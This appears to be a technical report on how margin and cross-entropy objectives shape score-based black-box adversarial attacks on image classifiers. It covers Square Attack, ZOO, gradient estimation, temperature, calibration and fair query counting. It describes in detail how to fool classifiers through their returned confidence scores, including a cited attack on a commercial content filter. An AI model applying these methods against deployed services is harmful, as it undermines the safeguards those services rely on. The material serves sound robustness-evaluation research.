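# Margin objectives over class probabilities in score-based black-box attacks

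## What does a score-based attacker see, and how does it search?

A score-based black-box attack tries to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. The attacker sends the classifier an input, reads the class probabilities it returns, alters the input slightly and sends it again, without seeing the classifier's weights. Researchers use such attacks to measure how robust a model is. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that the attacks also put at risk any online service that has to return confidence scores. To judge whether an alteration helped, the attacker reduces the returned probabilities to one number, the objective (some papers call it a fitness function or a loss). In this report, lower values are better for the attacker. A popular objective is the margin, roughly the gap between the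 probability of the class the attacker must beat and that of its strongest rival.

Take a classifier with four classes and a single query, a photograph of a cat:

| Class | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 4.0 | 0.774 |
| lynx | 2.5 | 0.173 |
| fox | 1.0 | 0.039 |
| sofa | 0.0 | 0.014 |

The label is "cat", the class with the highest score. Logits are the raw scores that the network computes, one per class, and they have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

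$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. Only differences between logits matter here. Adding 10 to all four would leave the probability column as it is, and the 1.5 points between cat and lynx fix the ratio of their probabilities at $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5 to 1.

### Goals, limits and access

An adversarial example is an input that stays close to the original and yet changes the classifier's answer. The definition in Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, has three conditions: the top class is no longer the true class $y$, the altered input $x'$ is still a valid image, and the change respects a perturbation bound,

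$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

With $p = \infty$, the bound limits the largest change to any single pixel value. With $p = 2$, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest barely change. Experiments on ImageNet (a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) often use a per-pixel bound $\epsilon$ of 8/255 or 0.05, which is about 3 or 5 per cent of the range when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

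An untargeted attacker succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. In the example, that could be lynx, fox or sofa, and lynx looks nearest. A targeted attacker needs the model to predict one particular class $t$. If $t$ is sofa, the attacker has to raise its probability from 1.4 per cent to above that of each of the other three classes, which is usually much harder.

What the attacker may see matters as much as the goal. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks every evaluation to state a threat model, meaning a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one nobody can show a claim of robustness to be false. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks along similar lines. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and the weights and can compute the gradient, the direction in which the objective changes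 fastest. A score-based attacker sees only the output scores; Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, count attacks on logits as score-based along with attacks on probabilities. A label-only attacker would see the word "cat" and nothing else, and so gets no sign of progress until the label flips. (There are also transfer attacks, which build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they work on the real one.)

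Mahmood and Rathbun offer a framework that states the threat model behind each reported success rate, so readers can tell which results from different papers can fairly be compared. The size of the perturbation bound alone can greatly change the success rate. In targeted experiments by Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (*An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*, 2020), Square Attack solved 97 per cent of images within 1,000 queries at $\epsilon = 0.05$, but only 20 per cent at $\epsilon = 0.005$, even with three times as many queries.

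### The search loop

Most score-based attacks share one skeleton:

```
best ← infinity;  used ← 0;  candidate ← start(original)
while used < budget:
    p ← query(candidate);  used ← used + 1
    if the top class in p meets the goal:  return candidate
    if objective(p) < best:  x ← candidate;  best ← objective(p)
    candidate ← project(x + proposed change)
return failure
```

The `project` step clips the candidate back inside the perturbation bound and the valid pixel range. The query budget is the largest number of model calls the attacker may make for one image. Suppose the objective is the probability of "cat". The first change lowers it from 0.774 to 0.751, so the attacker keeps the change. The next candidate scores 0.760, so the attacker discards it, but the query still counts towards the budget. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks,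 fits the query-based ones into the same four blocks: initialise, query, generate a perturbation, and check whether to accept it. Its score-based attacks start from an image that the model still classifies correctly and push it across the decision boundary, while its label-only attacks start from a misclassified image and move back towards the original.

Random search proposes random changes and keeps those that lower the objective. Andriushchenko and colleagues trace the idea to Rastrigin in 1963, and their Square Attack is its best-known use here. The version with a per-pixel bound starts by adding one-pixel-wide vertical stripes of random colour to the image, each as strong as the bound allows. It then recolours one randomly placed square at a time, and the squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With the published settings, on an image 224 pixels wide, the squares are about 50 pixels wide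 at the start and 3 pixels wide by the end of a 10,000-query run. Much of the efficiency comes from the proposals rather than the objective. On ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, replacing scattered random pixels with single-colour squares cut the average number of queries from 401 to 73, with the objective unchanged. On another network, VGG-16-BN, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

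Gradient estimation tries to recover the slope that a white-box attacker could compute directly. The attacker draws $m$ random directions $u_i$, takes a tiny step of size $\mu$ along each, and records how much the objective $f$ changes. In the estimator that Javeri and colleagues describe, each direction then gets a weight according to that change:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

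The attacker moves the image a short way against $\hat g$, projects it back inside the bound, and repeats. Each step takes $m + 1$ queries, so with $m = 50$, a budget of 10,000 queries allows 196 steps. Random search uses only whether the objective fell, but this estimator also uses the size of the change, which it divides by a very small number. That division amplifies any noise or rounding in the returned probabilities.

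### Counting queries

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of initially correctly classified images that the attacker causes the model to misclassify within a fixed query budget. A budget of 10,000 queries per image is common on ImageNet. Papers usually also report the mean and median number of queries, and many compute both over successful attacks only, as Andriushchenko and colleagues do in their main results.

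That habit can make a better attack look worse. Here are two attacks on the same five images, with a budget of 10,000:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 100 | 80 |
| Image 2 | 200 | 150 |
| Image 3 | 300 | 250 |
| Image 4 | fails | 4,000 |
| Image 5 | fails | 6,000 |
| Success rate | 60% | 100% |
| Mean, successes only | 200 | 2,096 |
| Median, successes only | 200 | 250 |
| Censored mean | 4,120 | 2,096 |

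Attack B needs fewer queries than attack A on every image that both solve, and it also solves the two images on which A fails. B's mean query count over successes is still ten times higher, because the two hard images are included in B's average but not A's. The censored mean removes this survivor bias by counting each failure as if it had used the full query budget. The paired mean removes it by averaging only over images that both attacks solve, which gives 200 queries for A and 160 for B.

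Published results show this bias. In Square Attack's own tests on the Inception v3 network under the Euclidean bound, the attack averaged 1,100 queries, against 651 for SimBA, an older method that tries one fixed direction at a time. But SimBA failed on 35.5 per cent of the images, and Square Attack on 7.1 per cent. When Andriushchenko and colleagues recomputed the averages over images that all the compared attacks solved, Square Attack needed 352 queries and SimBA 647. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, found the same effect when they modified an untargeted attack to settle early on one wrong class. Success on ResNet-50 rose from 85 to 98 per cent, but the median over successes also rose, from 335 iterations to 756, because the newly solved images took longer.

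The paired mean discards the images that only the better attack solved, and the censored mean depends on the experimenter's query budget. With a budget of 20,000 queries, attack A's censored mean would rise to 8,120 if images 4 and 5 remained unsolved, even though its results on the other three images would be the same. Zheng and colleagues also found some images hard for every query-based attack they tried, and one important reason is that these images lie far from the model's decision boundary. Any image that no attack solves adds the same large constant to every censored mean. It is probably safest to report the whole curve of success rate against queries used. Ughi, Abrol and Tanner compared attacks this way in 2020, and *STROKE* (2026), a paper on an attack that draws small occluding strokes, does the same.

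A comparison can be misleading if it treats iterations as queries or copies numbers from earlier papers. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that producing one candidate may take several queries, and in Tariolle and Yger's runs SimBA used 1.4 to 1.5 queries per iteration on average. Copied numbers may be based on different images or a different way of counting. *STROKE* reports the baselines it copied separately from those it reran under one protocol.

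### Temperature and calibration

The probabilities that the attacker reads depend on the temperature, a positive number $T$ that divides every logit before softmax. The cat photograph gets 0.774 for "cat" at $T = 1$, 0.950 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.546 at $T = 2$. Temperature never changes the order of the classes, so the label and the accuracy stay the same. It does change the gap between cat and lynx, which is 0.60 at $T = 1$, 0.90 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.29 at $T = 2$, and the attacker's objective may depend on that gap. As $T$ grows, the class probabilities become nearly equal, and as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the top class approaches 1.

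A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the observed rate of correct answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them are right. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) stresses, it doesn't show whether any single answer is correct.

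The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Say a model makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.95, of which 51 are right (0.85), and 40 at confidence 0.65, of which 28 are right (0.70). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This figure does not show that the model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, so *V-ECE* (2026) proposes separate estimates for overconfidence and underconfidence. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. A well-trained model puts most of its predictions in the top bins and leaves the low ones nearly empty, so *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning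 Systems* (2026) prefers bins that hold equal numbers of predictions.

Temperature scaling corrects much miscalibration by choosing the $T$ that best fits a set of held-out labelled examples. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were badly overconfident. A 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.5 per cent, which temperature scaling cut to 1.3 per cent. This overconfidence is no longer typical, at least for large image models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the best models of its time were much better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer models, including ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 to 1.6 per cent.

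A classifier can output extreme probabilities and still be well calibrated. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a classifier for CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, whose median top probability exceeds 0.99999. The median gap between its two highest logits is 14.4, which corresponds to a probability below one in a million for the second class. If such a model is right on practically all the images to which it assigns these extreme probabilities, it is well calibrated, but the attacker still has to find a useful signal in the seventh decimal place.

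## How is a margin objective computed from class probabilities?

A margin objective subtracts one class score from another. In an untargeted attack it is the score of the true class $y$ minus that of its strongest rival. In a targeted attack it is the score of the strongest rival minus that of the target class $t$:

$$M_{\text{untargeted}} = s_y - \max_{k \neq y} s_k \qquad\qquad M_{\text{targeted}} = \max_{k \neq t} s_k - s_t$$

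The scores $s_k$ can be the probabilities $p_k$, their natural logarithms $\log p_k$, or the logits $z_k$ if the service returns them. In each case, the margin is positive while the attack is failing and negative once the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Zheng and colleagues use this pair of formulas to describe score-based attacks in general.

For the cat photograph, the margins come out as follows:

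| Goal | Probability margin | Log-probability margin | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 0.774 − 0.173 = 0.60 | −0.26 − (−1.76) = 1.5 | 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 |
| Lynx | 0.774 − 0.173 = 0.60 | −0.26 − (−1.76) = 1.5 | 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 |
| Sofa | 0.774 − 0.014 = 0.76 | −0.26 − (−4.26) = 4.0 | 4.0 − 0.0 = 4.0 |

Lynx is the most probable class after cat, so an attack that targets lynx starts from the same objective value as an untargeted one. If fox then becomes more probable than lynx, the untargeted objective compares cat with fox, while the targeted objective still compares lynx with the most probable other class.

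The untargeted margin is the smallest gap between the true class and any wrong class. In logits, the true class, cat, leads lynx by 1.5, fox by 3.0 and sofa by 4.0, and the attacker needs to close only one of these gaps. The targeted margin is the largest gap between the target and any other class. If the target is sofa, it trails cat by 4.0, lynx by 2.5 and fox by 1.0, and the attacker has to close all three gaps. The class that sets the largest gap can change during the search, which is one reason some attackers don't use a margin for targeted goals. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025), for example, uses a margin for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones.

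The sign of the margin shows whether an attack has worked. Robey, Pappas and colleagues prove this for untargeted attacks in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023). If the lowest margin that any allowed change can reach is negative, the change that reaches it gives an adversarial example; otherwise, none exists. Their white-box attack runs a separate search against each wrong class and keeps the best result. On ImageNet that would mean 999 searches per image, so a practical substitute is to run one search that uses the most probable wrong class at each query.

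A cross-entropy objective has no such guarantee. Robey and colleagues show why with a pair of outputs, illustrated here for 1,000 classes. The first spreads the probability almost evenly, with 0.0011 on the true class and at most 0.0010 on any other. The second is a two-way split, with 0.4999 on the true class and 0.5001 on a single rival. Only the two-way split is a misclassification. Yet the logarithm of the true-class probability is −6.8 for the even spread and −0.7 for the two-way split, so an attacker who minimises it would choose the even spread. The margins are 0.0001 and −0.0002 respectively, so minimising the margin correctly favours the two-way split. An attacker who checks the predicted label after every query would still notice the two-way split if the search reached it. In practice, the danger is that the search moves towards even spreads and never reaches the two-way split.

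### From probabilities back to logits

In the table above, the log-probability margins equal the logit margins, and this holds for any softmax classifier. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_k \exp(z_k).$$

The sum on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another:

$$\log p_i - \log p_j = z_i - z_j.$$

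An attacker can therefore compute the logit margin exactly from unrounded probabilities, without seeing the logits. Bhagoji, He and colleagues, in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, used this identity to attack Clarifai's commercial content filter. They took the logarithms of the confidence scores that the filter returned, estimated gradients of the margin between them, and fooled the filter on 95.2 per cent of a sample of 21 images, with about 200 queries per image.

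Tariolle and Yger write that a margin objective requires the actual logits at every iteration, and they give this as a reason attackers can't always switch to one. That reason is weaker when a service returns full-precision softmax probabilities, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits. The margin can't be computed this way if the service returns only a ranking of the classes, or if it rounds the small probabilities involved to zero, since zero has no finite logarithm.

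Bhagoji and colleagues point out that an untargeted attacker needs only the two highest probabilities, because the true class ranks first until the attack succeeds. A targeted attacker needs the highest probability and the target class's probability, but a service that reports only its top five classes may leave out the target.

### When the scales disagree

The three scales agree on whether an attack has succeeded, but they can disagree on which of two failed candidates is the better one. Take two candidates in a four-class problem, with the true class listed first:

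A = (0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.08)

B = (0.40, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18)

| Objective | A | B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-class probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | B |
| Cross-entropy (log of true-class probability) | −0.69 | −0.92 | B |
| Probability margin | 0.20 | 0.18 | B |
| Log-probability margin | 0.51 | 0.60 | A |

An attacker who uses the log-probability margin keeps A, while one who uses any of the other three objectives keeps B. The log-probability margin depends only on the ratio of the true class's probability to that of its strongest rival, which is 1.67 in A and 1.82 in B. The probability margin is the difference between those two probabilities.

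A short formula connects the two margins. Write $r$ for the strongest rival and $M$ for the log-probability margin. Then

$$p_y - p_r = (p_y + p_r)\,\tanh(M/2).$$

The probability margin shrinks when the probabilities of the true class and its rival get closer, or when both classes lose probability to the remaining classes. The remaining classes hold 0.20 of the probability in A and 0.38 in B, which is enough to rank B ahead of A. A two-class problem has no remaining classes, so all four objectives rank every pair of candidates the same way.

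The eight numbers don't determine which candidate is closer to success. A has one close rival, while B has three that are slightly further off, and a random change to the image might raise any of them. The argument for A is that its gap is smaller on the scale on which the network computes its scores.

Dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ also divides the log-probability margin by $T$, so the ranking of candidates by that margin is the same at any fixed temperature. The ranking by probability margin can change with temperature. If the service ran the same model at a temperature of 3, the probability margins of A and B would be 0.052 and 0.053, and A would be the better candidate on both scales.

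### The hinge and its confidence parameter

Many attacks put a floor under the margin:

$$f = \max(M, -\kappa), \qquad \kappa \geq 0$$

The hinge keeps the objective constant once the margin has fallen to $-\kappa$, so lowering the margin further does not improve it. With $\kappa = 0$, the objective stops improving as soon as the attack succeeds. With a larger $\kappa$, it keeps improving until the model makes a more confident mistake. For example, in a targeted attack on the logarithmic scale, $\kappa = 2$ means that the objective improves until the target class is about 7.4 times ($e^2$) as probable as its strongest rival.

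The floor comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a paper on white-box attacks. Their attack has no fixed perturbation bound. It looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising the size of the change and the objective together:

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x')$$

The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Suppose $c = 1$ and two candidates both fool the classifier. Candidate C has a squared distortion of 1.0 and a margin of −0.1, and candidate D has a squared distortion of 1.5 and a margin of −2.0. Without a floor on the margin, C scores 0.9 and D scores −0.5, so the attacker would choose the larger change to gain unneeded confidence. With $\kappa = 0$, both margins count as zero, so C scores 1.0, D scores 1.5, and the attacker keeps the smaller change. With $\kappa = 2$, the scores return to 0.9 and −0.5,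 and the attacker chooses D. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to zero for ordinary attacks and raised it when they wanted adversarial examples that would also fool a different network.

The choice between the hinge and the plain margin matters little to an attack that works inside a fixed perturbation bound and stops at its first success, because the two are equal for every candidate it compares before stopping, all of which have positive margins. The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues uses the plain margin, with no floor. Zheng and colleagues write their general formula with a floor at zero, but their distortion term is zero inside the bound and infinite outside it, so no trade-off between margin and distortion can arise. In this setting, $\kappa$ is useful only if the attacker continues after the first success, for example to make the result more likely to transfer.

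### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

The preference for logits over probabilities goes back to an experiment in the same paper. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for targeted attacks on small convolutional networks, using 1,000 random instances. They reported the results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found the same ordering on CIFAR-10. They chose the target in three ways: the easiest of the nine wrong digits, a random one and the hardest. They also tried three ways of keeping pixel values valid. The table below gives the results for change of variables, which rewrites each pixel as a function that can't leave the valid range. Each cell shows the success rate, followed by the mean Euclidean distortion of the successful attacks.

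| Objective | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% (2.46) | 100% (4.35) | 100% (7.76) |
| Hinge on the probability margin | 80% (4.55) | 44% (3.22) | 18% (2.93) |
| Smoothed hinge on the probability margin | 77% (4.54) | 44% (3.47) | 17% (3.09) |
| Hinge on 0.5 minus the target's probability | 86% (5.01) | 55% (4.03) | 24% (3.55) |
| Shifted logarithm of the target's probability | 100% (1.97) | 100% (3.58) | 100% (6.42) |
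| Hinge on the logit margin | 100% (1.94) | 100% (3.47) | 100% (6.03) |
| Smoothed hinge on the logit margin | 100% (1.96) | 100% (3.53) | 100% (6.20) |

The hinge on the logit margin always succeeded, and it needed the least distortion of the objectives that did. The same hinge on probabilities failed on most random targets and on more than four in five of the hardest ones. Its mean distortion fell from 4.55 to 2.93 as the targets got harder because of survivor bias, since the mean covers only successful attacks. The success rate also depended on how the attack kept pixels within their limits. When Carlini and Wagner clipped the pixels after each step instead, the hinge on probabilities succeeded 83, 74 and 53 per cent of the time.

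Attacks using cross-entropy never failed, but their adversarial examples had 25 to 29 per cent more distortion than those from the logit hinge. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, which fits the distortion figures better than the success rates.

Carlini and Wagner explain the advantage of a logit margin through the constant $c$, which weights the objective against the distortion term. Moving in a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, they found that the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. The average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example. The search therefore needs a very large $c$ to start moving, and the average value was a million for the objective based on 0.5 minus the target's probability. After a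 few steps the gradient grows, the large $c$ makes the objective outweigh the distortion term, and the search takes an inefficient path to the target. With a logit margin, one value of $c$ can work throughout the search.

Carlini and Wagner also apply this argument to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. The target's probability is flat near the original image, but its logarithm still varies, because $-\log p_t$ is almost equal to the logit margin $z_y - z_t$ when the true class has nearly all the probability. The argument therefore explains why objectives on raw probabilities did badly, but leaves it rather unclear why cross-entropy needed more distortion.

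The experiment measured distortion and success, but did not measure how many queries an attack needs. The attacker could compute exact gradients and ran 20 rounds of search for the best $c$, each with 10,000 gradient steps. A black-box attacker with a budget of 10,000 queries cannot compute exact gradients and can evaluate the model far fewer times.

Later white-box results, however, favour the probability margin. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attacked 29 image classifiers trained on adversarial examples, including the top ten on a public robustness leaderboard for CIFAR-10. They compared the probability margin with the logit margin, cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio, which divides the logit margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The probability margin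 was the strongest on every model. Accuracy under attack was 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points lower than with the best of the other three, and 1.22 points lower on average on ImageNet. On one large ImageNet model, a Swin transformer, accuracy under attack was 59.3 per cent with the logit margin and 58.0 per cent with the probability margin.

Xie and colleagues explain the advantage by splitting each margin into two cross-entropy terms. One term pushes the true class down and the other pulls the strongest rival up. The logit margin adds the two with equal weight:

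$$\nabla (z_y - z_r) = \nabla \log p_y - \nabla \log p_r$$

The probability margin weights each term by the current probability of its class:

$$\nabla (p_y - p_r) = p_y \nabla \log p_y - p_r \nabla \log p_r$$

When the rival class has a low probability, most of the weight is on lowering the true class's probability, which leaves the choice of rival open. As the two probabilities approach each other, the weights become more equal and the search concentrates on the leading rival.

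The two findings are compatible because the problem Carlini and Wagner describe can't arise in the later experiment. Xie and colleagues worked inside a fixed perturbation bound, so there was no $c$ to choose. Their attacks also used only the sign of each gradient component, so a gradient of one millionth moved a pixel as far as a gradient of one half. Raw probabilities are a poor objective when the size of the gradient matters and the gradient is tiny, but they can be slightly better than logits when only its direction matters.

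### Why black-box attacks took logarithms

An attacker who estimates gradients from queries depends heavily on the size of the changes in the objective. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, brought Carlini and Wagner's attack into the black-box setting (the name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, meaning optimisation from function values alone). They had to replace two things that a black-box attacker lacks, the logits and the gradients. For the logits they substituted the logarithms of the returned probabilities. Their targeted objective is

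$$f = \max\Bigl(\max_{k \neq t} \log p_k - \log p_t,\; -\kappa\Bigr),$$

and the untargeted one applies the same floor to $\log p_y - \max_{k \neq y} \log p_k$. By the identity above, this is Carlini and Wagner's best objective again, computed from what the service returns. Chen and colleagues kept the distortion term as well, so the hinge still had work to do.

ZOO estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time, querying the image with that value raised by 0.0001 and then lowered by 0.0001. A colour image for the Inception-v3 network has 268,203 such values, so a full gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore updates pixel values in small batches, and each pair of queries has to give a usable slope estimate.

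Raw probabilities often don't provide a useful margin. Chen and colleagues called taking the logarithm essential, because in a well-trained network one class usually has a far higher probability than all the others. Suppose the true class has probability 0.9998 and its strongest rival 0.0001, and a change to the image doubles the rival to 0.0002 and lowers the true class to 0.9997. The probability margin falls by only 0.0002, while the log-probability margin falls by 0.69, from 9.21 to 8.52. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) used the same objective, usually with $\kappa = 0$, in a later zeroth-order attack and gave the same reason for the logarithm (*On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*).

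Almost all of the benefit comes from taking the logarithm of the rival class's probability. In the example just given, the logarithm of the true-class probability moves only from −0.0002 to −0.0003, so an untargeted cross-entropy objective is about as flat as the raw probabilities. Bhagoji and colleagues encountered this problem when they estimated gradients with both objectives. A probing step of 0.01 was enough for the logit margin, but cross-entropy needed a step of 1.0 before the returned probabilities changed enough to be useful. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a step of 1.0 spans the whole range from black to white.

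## Does the search method change how much the objective matters?

Yes, because an attacker who only compares candidates needs an objective that puts them in a useful order, while one who estimates gradients also needs differences in value that are large enough to measure. Two objectives can therefore produce the same attack under random search and very different attacks under gradient estimation.

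### Searches that only compare

In random search, a fall of 0.3 in the objective and a fall of 0.000001 have the same effect. If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then

$$g(f(a)) < g(f(b)) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad f(a) < f(b),$$

so replacing the objective $f$ with $g(f)$ changes no decision. The logarithm is strictly increasing. True-class probability and true-class cross-entropy therefore give identical attacks in exact arithmetic: with the same random seed, both runs propose the same changes, keep the same ones and stop at the same query.

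The argument also covers SimBA. As described in *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the attacker adds a fixed direction to the image and keeps the change if the true-class probability falls. If it doesn't fall, the attacker tries subtracting the same direction. Both tests only compare probabilities, so taking logarithms would not change the result of either test.

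With two classes, the margin leads to the same decisions too, since it ranks candidates in the same order. With three or more, the two searches can make opposite decisions:

| | Cat | Lynx | Fox | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

An attacker who minimises the probability of "cat" would keep candidate 1 and reject candidate 2. One who minimises the margin would do the opposite, on either the probability or the logarithmic scale. After one such disagreement, the two searches continue from different images, so any later proposal may affect them differently.

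Rounding weakens the equivalence between a probability and its logarithm. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so true-class probabilities of 0.99999999 and 0.999999995 are both stored as exactly 1. The attacker sees a tie and discards the better candidate. Computing the logarithm directly from the logits still distinguishes the two, as does reading the rival's probability, because floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 1.

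### Square Attack step by step

Square Attack is the standard example of a search that only compares. The version with a per-pixel bound $\epsilon$ runs as follows:

1. Add the random vertical stripes to the image, query the model and record the margin.
2. Set the size of the next square. It covers 5 per cent of the pixels at first. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations.
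3. Choose a random position for the square. For each of the three colour channels, choose either $-2\epsilon$ or $+2\epsilon$ at random and add it to every pixel in the square.
4. Clip the result to within $\epsilon$ of the original image and to the valid pixel range. Since the added amount is twice the bound, each value lands on one edge of its allowed range, wherever it was before. The square therefore has one of eight possible colour shifts.
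5. Query the model. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise keep the new image if its margin is strictly lower than the best so far, discard it if not, and return to step 2.

The default untargeted objective is the plain margin. (For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues switch to cross-entropy.)

In the runs that Andriushchenko and colleagues plotted for difficult images, a single square rarely lowered the margin by much. So most decisions are between nearly equal candidates, where two objectives are most likely to disagree. A poor decision probably does less harm in Square Attack than in SimBA, because Square Attack can recolour a bad square later. SimBA's directions are all orthogonal, so no later step can undo an earlier one.

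Chance also affects any comparison between objectives. Over ten runs with different random seeds, Square Attack's average query count was 72 on an ordinary ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of 2. On a small MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, it was 299, with a standard deviation of 47. A gap of ten queries between two objectives could therefore easily be due to chance on the MNIST network, but probably not on the ResNet-50.

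Theory gives little help in choosing between the objectives. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search approaches a point where the objective's gradient is zero, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The proof assumes a smooth objective, but the margin is not smooth at points where the highest-scoring competing class changes. The proof is also for a variant of the attack that picks a separate random sign for each pixel in the square, which needs about twice as many queries in practice.

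### Gradient estimation and vanishing slopes

ZOO estimates a gradient by nudging one pixel value at a time. *Output Randomization* (2021) gives the usual two-sided formula for pixel value $i$:

$$g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a change of one unit in that pixel value alone, and $h$ is the size of the probe. A full estimate takes two queries per pixel value.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reduced the number of queries with natural evolution strategies (NES), which probes random directions that change all the pixels at once. According to *NATTACK* (2019), this attack minimised the raw score of the true class and moved each pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of the estimated gradient.

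The sign matters because the slope of a probability can be tiny. With two classes, the probability margin is $P = \tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the logit margin. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sech}^2(m/2)\,\nabla m = 2\,p_y\,p_r\,\nabla m.$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the one for probabilities is shorter by a factor of $2 p_y p_r$, which shrinks quickly as the model becomes more confident:

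| Logit margin | Probability margin | Fall in probability margin when $m$ falls by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 0.99991 | 0.00001 |
| 14.4 | 0.999999 | 0.0000001 |

The last row matches the median gap of the very confident CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier. In that row, the change is only about two steps of single-precision arithmetic.

If the attacker moves the image by a fixed multiple of the estimated gradient, a multiple that works well at $m = 1$ gives steps more than 4,000 times too short at $m = 10$. Two common fixes are to divide the gradient by its length or, as Xie and colleagues did, to keep only the signs of its components. Both cancel any factor that multiplies every component.

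The cancellation requires small probes. If, at $m = 10$, one random direction lowers $m$ by 3 and another raises it by 3, the two changes are the same size on the logit scale. But on the probability scale the fall is about 20 times as large as the rise, so the estimate gives far more weight to the first direction. Normalising the estimate afterwards can't correct these relative weights.

ZOO's Newton version rescales in another way. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the attacker divides the estimated slope by the estimated curvature if the curvature is positive, and otherwise uses the slope alone. The division would cancel a constant factor in the objective. However, the probability margin curves downwards when $m$ is positive, so where the logit margin is nearly linear in a pixel, the curvature is negative and the attacker uses the tiny slope undivided. ZOO avoids this by using log-probabilities.

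### Noise and rounding

Normalising the steps restores the length of the update but not the information lost from the service's answers. Suppose each returned margin contains random noise of about 0.001. At $m = 1$, a fall of 0.1 in the logit margin changes the returned margin by 40 times the noise. At $m = 10$, the change is one hundredth of the noise, and the attacker would have to average roughly 10,000 repeated queries to reduce the noise to the size of the change. The sign rule can make matters worse, because a pixel with no real influence still moves the full distance in a direction set by the noise.

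Rounding can erase the change. If the service rounds to five decimal places, it returns 0.99995 and 0.00005 at both $m = 10$ and $m = 9.9$. The estimated slope is then exactly zero, and taking logarithms of the rounded numbers doesn't help. If the service adds noise to its probabilities, taking logarithms magnifies the noise along with the signal.

The remaining option is a larger probe, but that increases the approximation error. Chen and colleagues give the error of the two-sided formula as order $h^2$, before any error from limited numerical precision. *You Only Query Once* (2021) describes the same trade-off for random directions, where a large probe biases the estimate and a small one makes it unstable.

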